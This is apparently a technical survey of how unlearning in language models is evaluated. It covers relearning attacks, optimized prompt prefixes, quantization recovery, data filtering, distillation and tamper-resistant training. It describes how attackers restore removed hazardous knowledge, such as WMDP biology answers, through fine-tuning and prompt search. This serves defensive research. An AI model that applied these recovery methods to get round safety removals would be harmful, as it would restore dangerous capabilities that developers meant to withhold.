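When a model's score rises after a recovery test, the knowledge may already have been in the model, or the test may have supplied it. Further training is the clearest case. *BLADE* (2026) takes models altered to forget some of *TOFU*'s invented authors and trains them for one pass through the forget set. Models altered by the paper's own method and by a rival method both showed less forgetting afterward, but a model never trained on these authors would also have learned about them from that pass.

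The overlap between retraining data and test questions can be harder to spot. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, point to an earlier test that used the first three Harry Potter books to retrain a model that was supposed to have forgotten the series. Some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are, could be answered from those books.

### How much a test can carry in

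Feng and colleagues showed that further training can raise a model's scores on facts that the training data does not contain. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of *TOFU*'s 200 invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before the authors were invented, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on held-out questions about other authors rose significantly. The model could not have remembered these authors, so it must have learned surface cues from the training questions and applied them to the held-out ones.

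Prompts can carry information too. The automated search that Łucki and colleagues ran on Zephyr-7B produced a prefix of 100 tokens, which raised the RMU model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to almost 55 percent. Feng and colleagues estimate how much such a prefix could hold. The model chooses from a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so 100 tokens can carry

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

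Naming one of four options takes 2 bits, so spelling out the right answers to 55 percent of 1,300 questions would take

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The prefix therefore has enough room for every answer the model got right. Matching the model's accuracy takes even less room, because guessing already gets a quarter of the answers right. The formula for the information in a model's choice gives only about 0.29 bits per question at 55 percent accuracy, or about 380 bits in total.

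The prefix has room for the answers, but the search used fewer than ten questions, so it had little opportunity to collect the answers to the other 1,260 or so. The original model could answer many of those, but the search used it only on the few questions it had.

Feng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted to them, then used that copy and seven of the questions to search for a prefix. Putting this prefix in front of the questions raised the ordinary Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. Nobody had removed anything from this model, so the prefix cannot have recovered removed knowledge.

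They interpret the rise as knowledge that the prefix injected. The prefix may instead have helped a small model make better use of what it already knew. Optimizing a second prefix on a copy of the model that had never seen the answers would help to separate these explanations. Under either explanation, a 14-point rise after a prompt search is weak evidence that an altered model has kept the knowledge it was meant to forget.

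Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add. One measure that respects such a limit, the adversarial compression ratio, divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If a 10-token prompt produces a 200-token passage, most of the passage must have come from the model. The measure works less well for multiple-choice questions, because a single token can carry about 15 bits and the answer to a four-option question takes only 2.

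### Training on some facts and testing on others

Hu and colleagues avoided teaching the answers again by keeping them out of the data they used for retraining. They made Phi-1.5 forget ten of *TOFU*'s authors, chose one book by each, and set aside every question that mentioned it. They then trained the model on the remaining forget-set questions and checked whether it could name the omitted books. It did so more than 70 percent of the time after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning.

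An experiment with invented lists of first names suggests why this works. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to memorize the lists, some of which repeated the pair "Anthony Mark", and then made it forget them. Afterward, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on the same lists, each cut off just after "Anthony", so the new data never included "Mark". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, the model again wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" in all 100 test prompts. When the pair had occurred three times, it did so in 23, and when the pair had occurred once, in none. The unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them, so restoring the first also restored the second.

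*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) turns this idea into a general test, starting from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the fact to be removed is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the original model's weights would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights after unlearning would be the same either way, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) must be zero, where Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning.

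Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with held-out facts:

1. Collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide them at random into five groups of 157 questions.
4. Train the altered model on four of the groups.
5. Test it on the fifth.
6. Give the original model the same training and test, and divide the altered model's accuracy by the original's. The result is the *recovery rate*.

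The training in the fourth step should undo any general tendency to withhold this kind of fact. If the held-out facts are still in the weights, the model should then be able to state them too. If they are gone, training on the other four groups cannot teach them, so the tester can train for much longer than would be safe if the test reused the training facts.

Keeping the training and test questions independent takes work. WMDP contains near-duplicates, such as two questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep. Deeb and Roger removed questions that were too similar or that tested a skill, leaving 785 of 3,260. They used two other sets of facts that models learn in ordinary training, the years of twentieth-century events and MMLU questions divided so that the training and test groups covered different subjects.

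On all three sets, Llama 3 8B had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent after unlearning with RMU, gradient difference, or training on wrong answers, when the method had lowered its accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 percent. The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 80 percent and the altered one 70.4, the rate would be 88 percent. By the formula for knowing and guessing, the original would know 73 percent of the answers and the altered model 61 percent, which is 83 percent as many. Most of the knowledge survived by either calculation.

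To check whether the test itself taught the answers, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and gave the same training to a model that had never seen them. Its best accuracy on the held-out birth years was 31.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for chance. Taking the best of many readings, at different learning rates and stages of training, pushes that figure upward. The same control is impossible for the other three sets because no version of Llama 3 8B exists without those facts, so the 88 percent depends on how well the researchers removed the overlap.

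They also checked that the test finds hidden knowledge. They taught a model the invented birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning while changing only the second half, so the first half still held everything it had learned. Unlearning cut accuracy on the forgotten birthdays from 98 to 35 percent, and the test brought it back to 83.

The result was different when the model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and the unlearning could change every layer. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 percent for the other two methods, a rate that may be close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, as *TOFU* does, will make some unlearning methods look more robust than they are on knowledge from ordinary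 training. The evidence comes from one dataset, and the result depended on a small detail of it. In an earlier version, a few of the invented people shared a name, and the test recovered the birthdays. Prompted by a reviewer's question, the researchers removed the duplicate names, and the test no longer recovered most of the birthdays for those two methods.

A low recovery rate does not prove that the information was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also works only on knowledge that can be split into separate facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a general ability such as writing code.

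Some people think the test is too strict. In the discussion below Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, one reader imagined perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter from a model. This might leave a gap of exactly the right shape, so that a little related training would let the model recover the facts. Roger replied that someone trying to misuse the model might exploit the same gap. His reply fits the definition, because a gap from which the facts can be worked out still contains information about them.

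*Erase or Hide?* (2025) trains the altered model on 10 or 30 percent of the forget set and tests it on the rest. For one benchmark, it uses only questions that the altered model got wrong, so that lucky guesses do not count as knowledge. But a model that knows nothing starts at zero on those questions, and if further training makes it guess afresh, it will get about a quarter of them right when there are four options, which can look like recovered knowledge. A model that starts at 26 percent accuracy also has more room to rise than one that starts at 40, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods using versions with nearly the same accuracy before the test.

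### Tests that add nothing about the forget set

Some recovery tests cannot teach a model anything about the forgotten material because they use no data about it. One is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values. Suppose these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, and that unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so rounding erases the change. An unlearning method that must preserve a model's other abilities tends to change each weight only a little, so the rounded model can end up almost the same as a rounded copy of the original.

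*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested 4-bit rounding on *MUSE*. Before rounding, models altered by methods that protect general ability kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After rounding, they kept 83 percent. Rounding did not bring knowledge back after plain gradient ascent, but only because that method had left the model unusable.

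A higher score after rounding shows that the knowledge was in the weights, but an unchanged score may only mean that unlearning moved the weights too far for rounding to reverse the change. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) applied 4-bit rounding on *MUSE* too. On one of four measures of remembered material, the score for a simplified version of NPO rose from 0 to 71. RMU's scores fell by 3 to 11 points on all four measures, although Deeb and Roger's test showed that RMU had hidden most of what it seemed to remove.

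Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, combine rounding with two tests that change only how the model is questioned. One samples answers according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely word. The other repeats the key words of the question. They also ask *multi-hop* questions, which require the model to combine facts. For example, they test whether a model still knows that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France by asking on which continent he held citizenship.

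The table shows the percentage of successfully forgotten questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly during the test, first for direct questions and then for multi-hop ones. PALU is a recent method that makes the model uncertain about the first words of a forgotten answer.

| Unlearning method | Random sampling | Rounded weights | Repeated key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 / 56 | 86 / 89 | 52 / 63 |
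| NPO | 49 / 59 | 82 / 82 | 31 / 34 |
| RMU | 74 / 76 | 59 / 76 | 59 / 60 |
| PALU | 4 / 6 | 4 / 13 | 1 / 2 |

The results depend on the model. On Qwen3 32B, rounding recovered the answers to 87 percent of the direct questions after NPO but only 18 percent after RMU. PALU resisted recovery on Llama, but it also halved the model's performance on a reasoning test.

Qian and colleagues conclude that answers to multi-hop questions are often easier to recover than answers to direct ones. Some of the difference may be luck, because there are far fewer continents than countries to guess from. The table also counts only questions that the altered model had failed, so a model that was guessing would still get some right on a second attempt. Testing a model that never knew the facts would show how many, but the recovery rate does not include that comparison.

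### Comparing how fast two models learn

A tester who wants to train on the forget set can give the same training to a model that was never trained on it, then compare how fast that model and the unlearned model learn. Deeb and Roger point out that without this comparison, the tester can't tell whether recovery in 20 steps is fast or slow.

Suppose the developer in the virology example has an altered model and a retrained one that never saw the 3,000 specialist documents. The tester trains both on questions about those documents and records their accuracy on the same questions. The numbers here are invented:

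| Training steps | 0 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 28% | 34% | 42% | 88% |
| Altered model | 27% | 48% | 67% | 91% |

*OpenUnlearning* turns such a comparison into a ratio, the retrained model's gain divided by the altered model's gain, capped at 1. After ten steps, the retrained model has gained 14 points and the altered model 40, so the ratio is 0.35, and the altered model clearly retains old knowledge. After 40 steps, the same two models have gained 60 and 64 points, and the ratio of 0.94 looks like successful removal. Any model learns the answers given enough training, so the comparison is informative only before the retrained model has caught up.

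The training settings matter just as much. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same relearning to the altered models and to a reference model trained only on the retain set. With plain gradient descent, none of the models recovered anything. With Adafactor, another common training algorithm, they all lost their general abilities. Neither setting can be used to distinguish good removal from bad, but a developer who reported only the first could claim that the model resisted relearning. The strongest attack trained on a mixture of forget and retain data.

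An altered model can also learn more slowly than the retrained one. *UNO* (2025) made image generators forget a class of pictures and then trained them for 50 steps on 20 examples. On handwritten digits, every altered model produced fewer pictures of the forgotten class than the retrained model after the same training, but on photographs of faces, every altered model produced more. *UNO* did not make this comparison on ImageNet, its largest dataset, because training a generator from scratch would have been too expensive.

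A model may relearn slowly because it is damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained altered versions of Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Versions that had come to handle general text very differently regained little, because they no longer worked properly.

### Testing the metrics

All of these designs depend on a metric that detects knowledge when it is present. *OpenUnlearning* examined 12 metrics. The researchers trained 30 copies of Llama 3.2 1B on material about the *TOFU* authors in the forget set, presented in forms such as biographies and reworded questions, and trained another 30 similarly but without that material. A metric's *faithfulness* is the AUROC with which it separates the two groups.

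The study then took about 400 models altered by eight unlearning methods and dropped those that had lost more than 20 percent of their general ability or that still scored as knowing the material on the metric being tested. If a metric is trustworthy, rounding a model's weights should not change the result, and retraining an altered model on the forget set should not make its score recover faster than the retain-only model's. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which is low if any component is low, so a useless metric that always gave the same number could not score well on stability alone.

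| Metric | Faithfulness | Stability under rounding | Stability under relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE (word overlap with the right answer) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
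| Min-K% membership attack | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength did best. It measures how little of an answer a tester has to supply before the model completes the rest correctly. Exact memorization, the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them, came second. The truth ratio, on which *TOFU*'s forget quality is based, was the most faithful, but models that passed it often relearned quickly. Membership attacks, which *MUSE* uses to measure privacy leakage, separated the two groups well, but rounding the weights easily changed their results.

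The 12 stability scores in this ranking come from different sets of models, because each metric was used to select the altered models for its own stability test. All of these models started from one small model and one set of invented authors. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the exercise with 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles images as well as text, and got a different order. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, came first, and a version of ROUGE, which had been eighth of 12 in *OpenUnlearning*, came second. The statistical test behind forget quality was the most faithful of the 13 but less stable than the truth ratio.

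## Has any removal withstood further training of the weights?

Most altered models regain the removed information after very little further training. A version of Zephyr-7B altered with RMU, for example, regained it after training on five examples. Researchers have had more success by filtering the data before training, by training a newly initialised model to copy an altered model's behaviour, and by training a model against simulated attacks.

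No removal method can withstand unlimited training, because even a model that has never seen a subject can learn it from enough text. A claim of resistance therefore needs to state how much training the model withstood and on what material. Suppose a model answers 28 percent of virology questions correctly after training on 1 million tokens of virology papers, 35 percent after 100 million and 65 percent after 10 billion. The same model could be called resistant or a failure, depending on which result is reported.

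### Filtering the data before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Strictly speaking, this removes nothing from the models, because they never learn the material. It produces a retrained reference whose forget set is the documents the filter took out.

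A language model picked out 6,178 technical terms for the filter from the specialist papers that accompany WMDP's biology questions. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed about 8 percent of the web pages and 9 percent of the documents in a shorter final stage of training, which used more scientific text. The weak filter treated the web pages the same way, but in the final stage it sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which dropped only about half of them. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation.

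The list of terms caught 98 percent of the relevant documents in a test, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. Even so, the weakly filtered model scored 44.7 percent on MMLU, compared with 45.7 percent for the unfiltered one.

Many of the WMDP biology questions can be guessed from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, and three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly when shown only the options. The table therefore separates these 405 questions from the other 868 and shows the percentage of each group that each model answered correctly before any attack.

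| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 that models can guess from the options | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |

The filtered models stayed well above 25 percent on the 868 harder questions, presumably because general biology, or documents that the filter missed, helped them answer some. They scored about 25 percent when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. To check whether the filtered models were just unused to multiple-choice tests, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points, so the gap remained.

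In their main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 24,453 specialist papers twice over, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The papers included some that the question writers had used, so the attack could teach some of the answers directly. They report that the filtered models resisted for the whole run and withstood more than ten times as much training as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

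Training on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid representation rerouting, the method that had looked best in Che and colleagues' tests. The filtered models did worse than their rivals against only one of the attacks that changed weights or activations. That attack changed the activations and raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores. It failed when the options were hidden, so it may have improved the models' guessing. The filtered models also did worse than their rivals when the prompt included 16 solved questions.

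These results cover a small amount of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the full quiz. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scores 72 percent. Before the attack, the filtered and unfiltered models differed by only about nine points on the harder questions.

### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the relevant abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason about the text. Adding representation rerouting, which disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, prevented this. But no combination of defenses withstood a tester who first trained the model on the specialist papers and then put the abstract in the prompt. O'Brien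 and colleagues note that a model adds little when the abstract is available, because anyone who can find it can read it.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-weight model that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Compared with its unfiltered counterpart, the model was only slightly harder to train to comply with harmful requests, and examples in the prompt got it to comply more easily. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that explaining a laboratory method takes precise knowledge that only a few documents contain, whereas a model can learn a tendency to comply from almost anywhere.

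*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators. It fine-tuned generators on pictures that all four of its automated judges had rated entirely safe, and every generator then produced unsafe images more often. The rate rose by about 9 percentage points in two versions whose original training data contained no unsafe images.

Other results differ on how durable filtering is. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can reverse filtering with relatively few resources in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, still describes filtering as safer than the protections developers now add after training. It estimates that a developer could restore the missing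 material with fairly few resources, while an attacker would need many more.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, roughly 0.2 percent of the GPU time used to train the model, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, because making the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000. However, they do not know how an attack's success depends on the quality of its data.

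### Copying an altered model into fresh weights

Retraining on filtered data requires labeling the whole training set. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues looked for a less laborious method using *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next word.

Their first experiment shows why fresh weights matter. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, intending to remove the Korean, and trained a reference model from scratch on English alone. They then trained the original model to copy the reference's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs hardly differed. To try to restore the Korean, they trained the resulting model for 500 steps on about 8 million Korean tokens. At each point they counted the best result from ten learning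 rates, as a determined attacker would.

The original model's outputs had been matched to the reference's, and the two behaved almost identically, but the original model relearned Korean much faster. A student that started from random weights and copied the same reference's outputs relearned about as slowly as the reference did, so what survived in the original model must have been in its weights.

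A developer would not normally have the reference, so Lee and colleagues next used altered models as teachers. One experiment removed multiplication and division from a 300-million-weight model while trying to keep addition and subtraction. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted problems cut its accuracy on them from 87 to 1 percent, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88 to 80 percent. A student with random weights then learned from this model's outputs. The distillation data still included multiplication and division problems, but the teacher's predictions on them carried almost no information.

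Students of this kind relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. They resisted relearning less well when the teacher was poor. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher kept only 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and still had 7 percent on the other operations, and its student was easier to retrain.

Training a student from scratch costs about as much as training the original model. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which only partly resets the weights. The student starts from

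θ = (1 − α)·θₛ + α·β·N

where θₛ is the altered model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0, the student is the altered model itself. With α and β both at 1, it starts from random weights. The student then learns from the altered model's outputs until it regains 95 percent of that model's performance on the material to keep, or until it has gone through the training data once.

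The robustness scale runs from 0 for the altered model to 1 for a model trained on filtered data. If these two score 80 and 20 percent on the unwanted problems after relearning, and the UNDO model scores 35 percent, its robustness is (80 − 35) ÷ (80 − 20), or 0.75. Raising α increased both robustness and computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched filtered retraining with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It may save more on labelling, because it needed labels for only about 0.01 percent of the training data.

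The method did less well when Lee and colleagues used it to remove the WMDP knowledge from an existing model, Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion weights. The model became more resistant to relearning but lost some general ability, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. The table shows how the model's MMLU score changed as they discarded more of the old weights.

| α | MMLU after distillation |
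|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The model did no better than guessing at 0.6, the setting that had worked well in the small experiments. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of the 2 trillion that Gemma's developers had used, whereas the small models had needed 20 to 35 percent of their original data at this setting. They expect companies with the full data and more computing power to avoid the problem, but they did not test this.

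### Training against simulated attacks

An earlier method tries to make the model itself hard to retrain. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance) and tested it on Llama 3 8B. They first trained the model to turn its activations on hazardous text into random noise. They then repeated the following steps 750 times:

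1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how uncertain the attacked copy is about the next word in hazardous text.
3. Change the original model's weights so that a copy attacked in the same way would be more uncertain, while keeping its behaviour on ordinary text.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimize

λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

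where L₁ is low when the attacked copy is uncertain, L₂ is low when the model still handles ordinary text well, and the average E runs over different attacks. The λs set the balance. An earlier approach had tried to raise the attacker's prediction error instead. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this made the error explode in the first few steps of an attack but left it low later, so an attacker only had to keep going.

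The tests of TAR used up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives percent accuracy on the WMDP questions before the attacks and the average after them.

| Subject | Original model | RMU before → after | TAR before → after | MMLU: original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
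| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR resisted further training far better than RMU, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 points on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the removed one. The averages across attacks also overstate TAR's resistance, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR was weaker against attacks that trained only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates not used in its training.

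One attack trained the model first on harmless text and then on hazardous text. After this attack, a model protected by a version of TAR that had not simulated the sequence scored 58.7 percent in biology. When Tamirisa and colleagues added the sequence to the simulated attacks, the score fell to 29.7 percent. They see this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. It also means that a good result may reflect how closely the test attack resembles the attacks simulated in training.

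Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found weaknesses in the first released version of TAR. According to Tamirisa and colleagues, shuffling the attacker's training examples could change whether TAR withstood 1,000 steps of training. The model was also vulnerable to prompts.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the first problem to a software library that ignored their random seeds, so they had tested only orders already used to train TAR. After they fixed this, resistance still varied at 1,000 steps but was consistent at 500 in nearly all attacks. They traced the second problem to hazardous material in the data meant to preserve general ability, and the vulnerability disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained. The scores in the table come from the corrected version.

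Even the corrected version has critics. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it is delicate and takes a lot of compute, and because Qi's and Che's teams had both found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent. Qi and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined attackers they have tested against thoroughly. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) makes a broader criticism in its title.

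TAR rewards a model for failing to learn, so a low score on hazardous questions after an attack could mean either that the facts are gone or that training no longer works properly on that subject. Where TAR keeps this score low, the attack also damages the model's general ability. The developer may not mind this, but a customer who trained the model on data that included some virology could ruin it by accident. Training on economics texts did not cause this damage, and it raised accuracy by 5 points in economics and only 2 in hazardous biology.

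### Comparing the budgets

The filtered models have the largest attack budget of the three approaches, at 305 million tokens, compared with about 8 million in the Korean experiment. Relative to the original training, however, the Korean attack was larger, at about 0.8 percent of the reference model's training tokens, compared with about 0.06 percent for the filtered models. A larger model trained on more general biology text may learn virology from fewer papers, so neither figure can be assumed to apply to other models.

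Step counts are even less comparable, because attacks differ in how many examples they process per step. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies whose longest attacks ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. The 3,000-step attack, by Łucki and colleagues, processed one example per step, while the 500-step attacks on TAR processed up to 128, and so up to 21 times as many examples in total. The attack on the filtered models processed 160,000 examples, at least 2.5 times as many as any of those earlier attacks, and ran for more than three times as many steps as the longest of them.

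*DETER* (2026) counts how many tokens of medical text a model must train on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does, then divides that count by the number an ordinary filtered model of the same size needs. A model that needs 250 million tokens when the filtered model needs 100 million scores 2.5. Any model can learn the subject eventually, so the score measures how much training that takes, without requiring a choice of stopping point.

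*DETER* tests a method that combines filtering with training that pushes the model away from medical knowledge while it is still learning everything else. In a model with 113 million weights, this training made medical knowledge harder to restore even without filtering, but adding filtering gave the same protection with less damage to general ability. The largest model tested had about 1 billion weights, and *DETER* does not claim that the results extend to larger models or to dangerous knowledge.

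## Does passing one criterion imply passing another?

Suppose a language model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly on a topic that its developer wants to remove, and a model retrained without the topic's documents answers 400. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each question tests a separate fact, and each option is the right one for 250 questions. The developer compares four altered models:

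- The *guesser* is the original model with one extra step. Whenever a question concerns the topic, this step replaces the model's choice with a random one.
- The *bypassed* model has a linear eraser at layer 20 that hides which option is right. Later layers work out the answer again from other information.
- The *retrained* model is the reference itself.
- The *damaged* model has lost its knowledge of the topic and of neighbouring subjects.

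A tester trains a linear probe on layer 20 to predict the right option and scores it on new questions. To measure distance from the reference, he counts how often a model and the reference choose different options, much as Cao and Yang measured completeness. For relearning, he trains a copy of each model on half of the facts and asks about the other half, then repeats this on a fresh copy with the halves swapped, so that every question is held out once.

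| Model | Probe at layer 20 | Choices that differ from the reference's | Right answers on the topic | Right answers after relearning | Right answers on 1,000 questions about neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68% | 45% | 700 | 700 | 620 |
| Guesser | 68% | 75% | 250 | 690 | 620 |
| Bypassed | 25% | 44% | 680 | 690 | 610 |
| Retrained | 38% | 0% | 400 | 410 | 620 |
| Damaged | 25% | 75% | 250 | 260 | 260 |

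The guesser and the damaged model have the same accuracy on the topic. They also differ from the reference equally often there, because a choice unrelated to the question matches any given option a quarter of the time. After relearning, however, the guesser returns to 690 because it never lost the facts, while the damaged model stays near 250.

The retrained model fails the accuracy test. It answers 400 questions correctly, 11 standard errors above the 250 expected from guessing. To bring the score down to 250, the developer would have to suppress about 150 correct answers that the remaining documents support.

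The guesser passes only near-random accuracy, and the bypassed model passes only linear guardedness. The retrained model passes retrain equivalence and elicitation resistance, since its score after relearning is the standard for a model that never learned the material. The damaged model passes every criterion except retrain equivalence.

The four criteria form twelve ordered pairs. For eleven of them, at least one of these four models passes the first criterion and fails the second. None of the four passes retrain equivalence and fails elicitation resistance.

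### Published models with similar results

An invented model shows only that a combination of results is possible. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) found several of these combinations in image classifiers. They trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and used seven methods to make it forget the airplane class. A classifier retrained without airplanes never gives that label, so the target accuracy on airplane photographs is 0 percent, which is below the 10 percent that guessing would give.

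The table compares four of the altered or retrained models with the original. The probe is a new linear layer trained on the frozen representations with all ten labels. The last column gives centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the geometry of two models' representations of the same images and equals 1 when the geometries match. Each figure is an average over comparisons with ten retrained models.

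| Model | Airplanes, own answers | Other nine classes, own answers | Airplanes, linear probe | CKA on airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.58 |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 45.1% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 46.0% | 0.52 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 83.4% | 0.63 |
| UNSIR | 0% | 27.6% | 54.2% | 0.02 |

POUR-P resembles the guesser. It never labels an airplane correctly, but a linear probe can identify most of them. The probe was 98 percent accurate on the other classes, so it was not labeling everything an airplane.

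UNSIR, which disrupts the network with artificial noise and then repairs it, resembles the damaged model. Its probe result is hard to interpret because the probe was only 24 percent accurate on the other classes and may have predicted "airplane" too often.

The retrained classifier is not linearly guarded either. It was trained without labeled airplanes, but it learned shapes and textures from the other classes, and a probe can use these to identify 45 percent of the airplanes.

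A language model can come close to linear guardedness through damage, without any attempt to remove information. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) examined Cloe, a model converted so that its weights take only three values. A linear probe on Cloe's final layer chose the right option on 26.2 percent of 14,042 MMLU questions, compared with 43.8 percent for its teacher model. Cloe's score is still about three standard errors above chance, so a little information remains.

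### What a match with the retrained model guarantees

The result of any test of a model, whether by prompting, probing or further training, depends only on the model's weights and some added randomness. If the altered and retrained models have the same distribution of weights, every such test therefore has the same distribution of results on both. (ε, δ)-certified removal limits how well a tester can tell the two models apart, so it also limits how much more often a test can recover information from altered models than from retrained ones. For example, if a test recovers more than 500 right answers from 2 percent of retrained models, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 it can do so from at most about 2.3 percent of altered ones.

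Matching a retrained model guarantees only the same level of recoverability as that model, which may be high. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) points out that a retrained image classifier may learn a class it never saw, because features from other classes transfer to it. The paper therefore subtracts the retrained model's recoverability from the altered model's. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many combinations of method and class left the class easier to recover from the altered model than from the retrained one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, more combinations were at or below the retrained model's level.

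An altered model that matches the reference will also be guarded if the reference is, and will have 25 percent accuracy if the reference does.

### Why matching outputs is not enough

Most comparisons with a retrained model check only outputs, so they guarantee results only on tests that use the same outputs. Lee and colleagues trained a model to copy a retrained model's outputs, and it still relearned Korean quickly. The same happened with multiplication and division, and at every learning rate they tried.

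Yong and colleagues prove that two classifiers can agree on every input and still have different representations. A model unlearned with SCRUB comes close to this case. Its accuracy and probe results nearly equal a retrained model's, but its representations of airplanes are less similar to a retrained model's than they were before unlearning.

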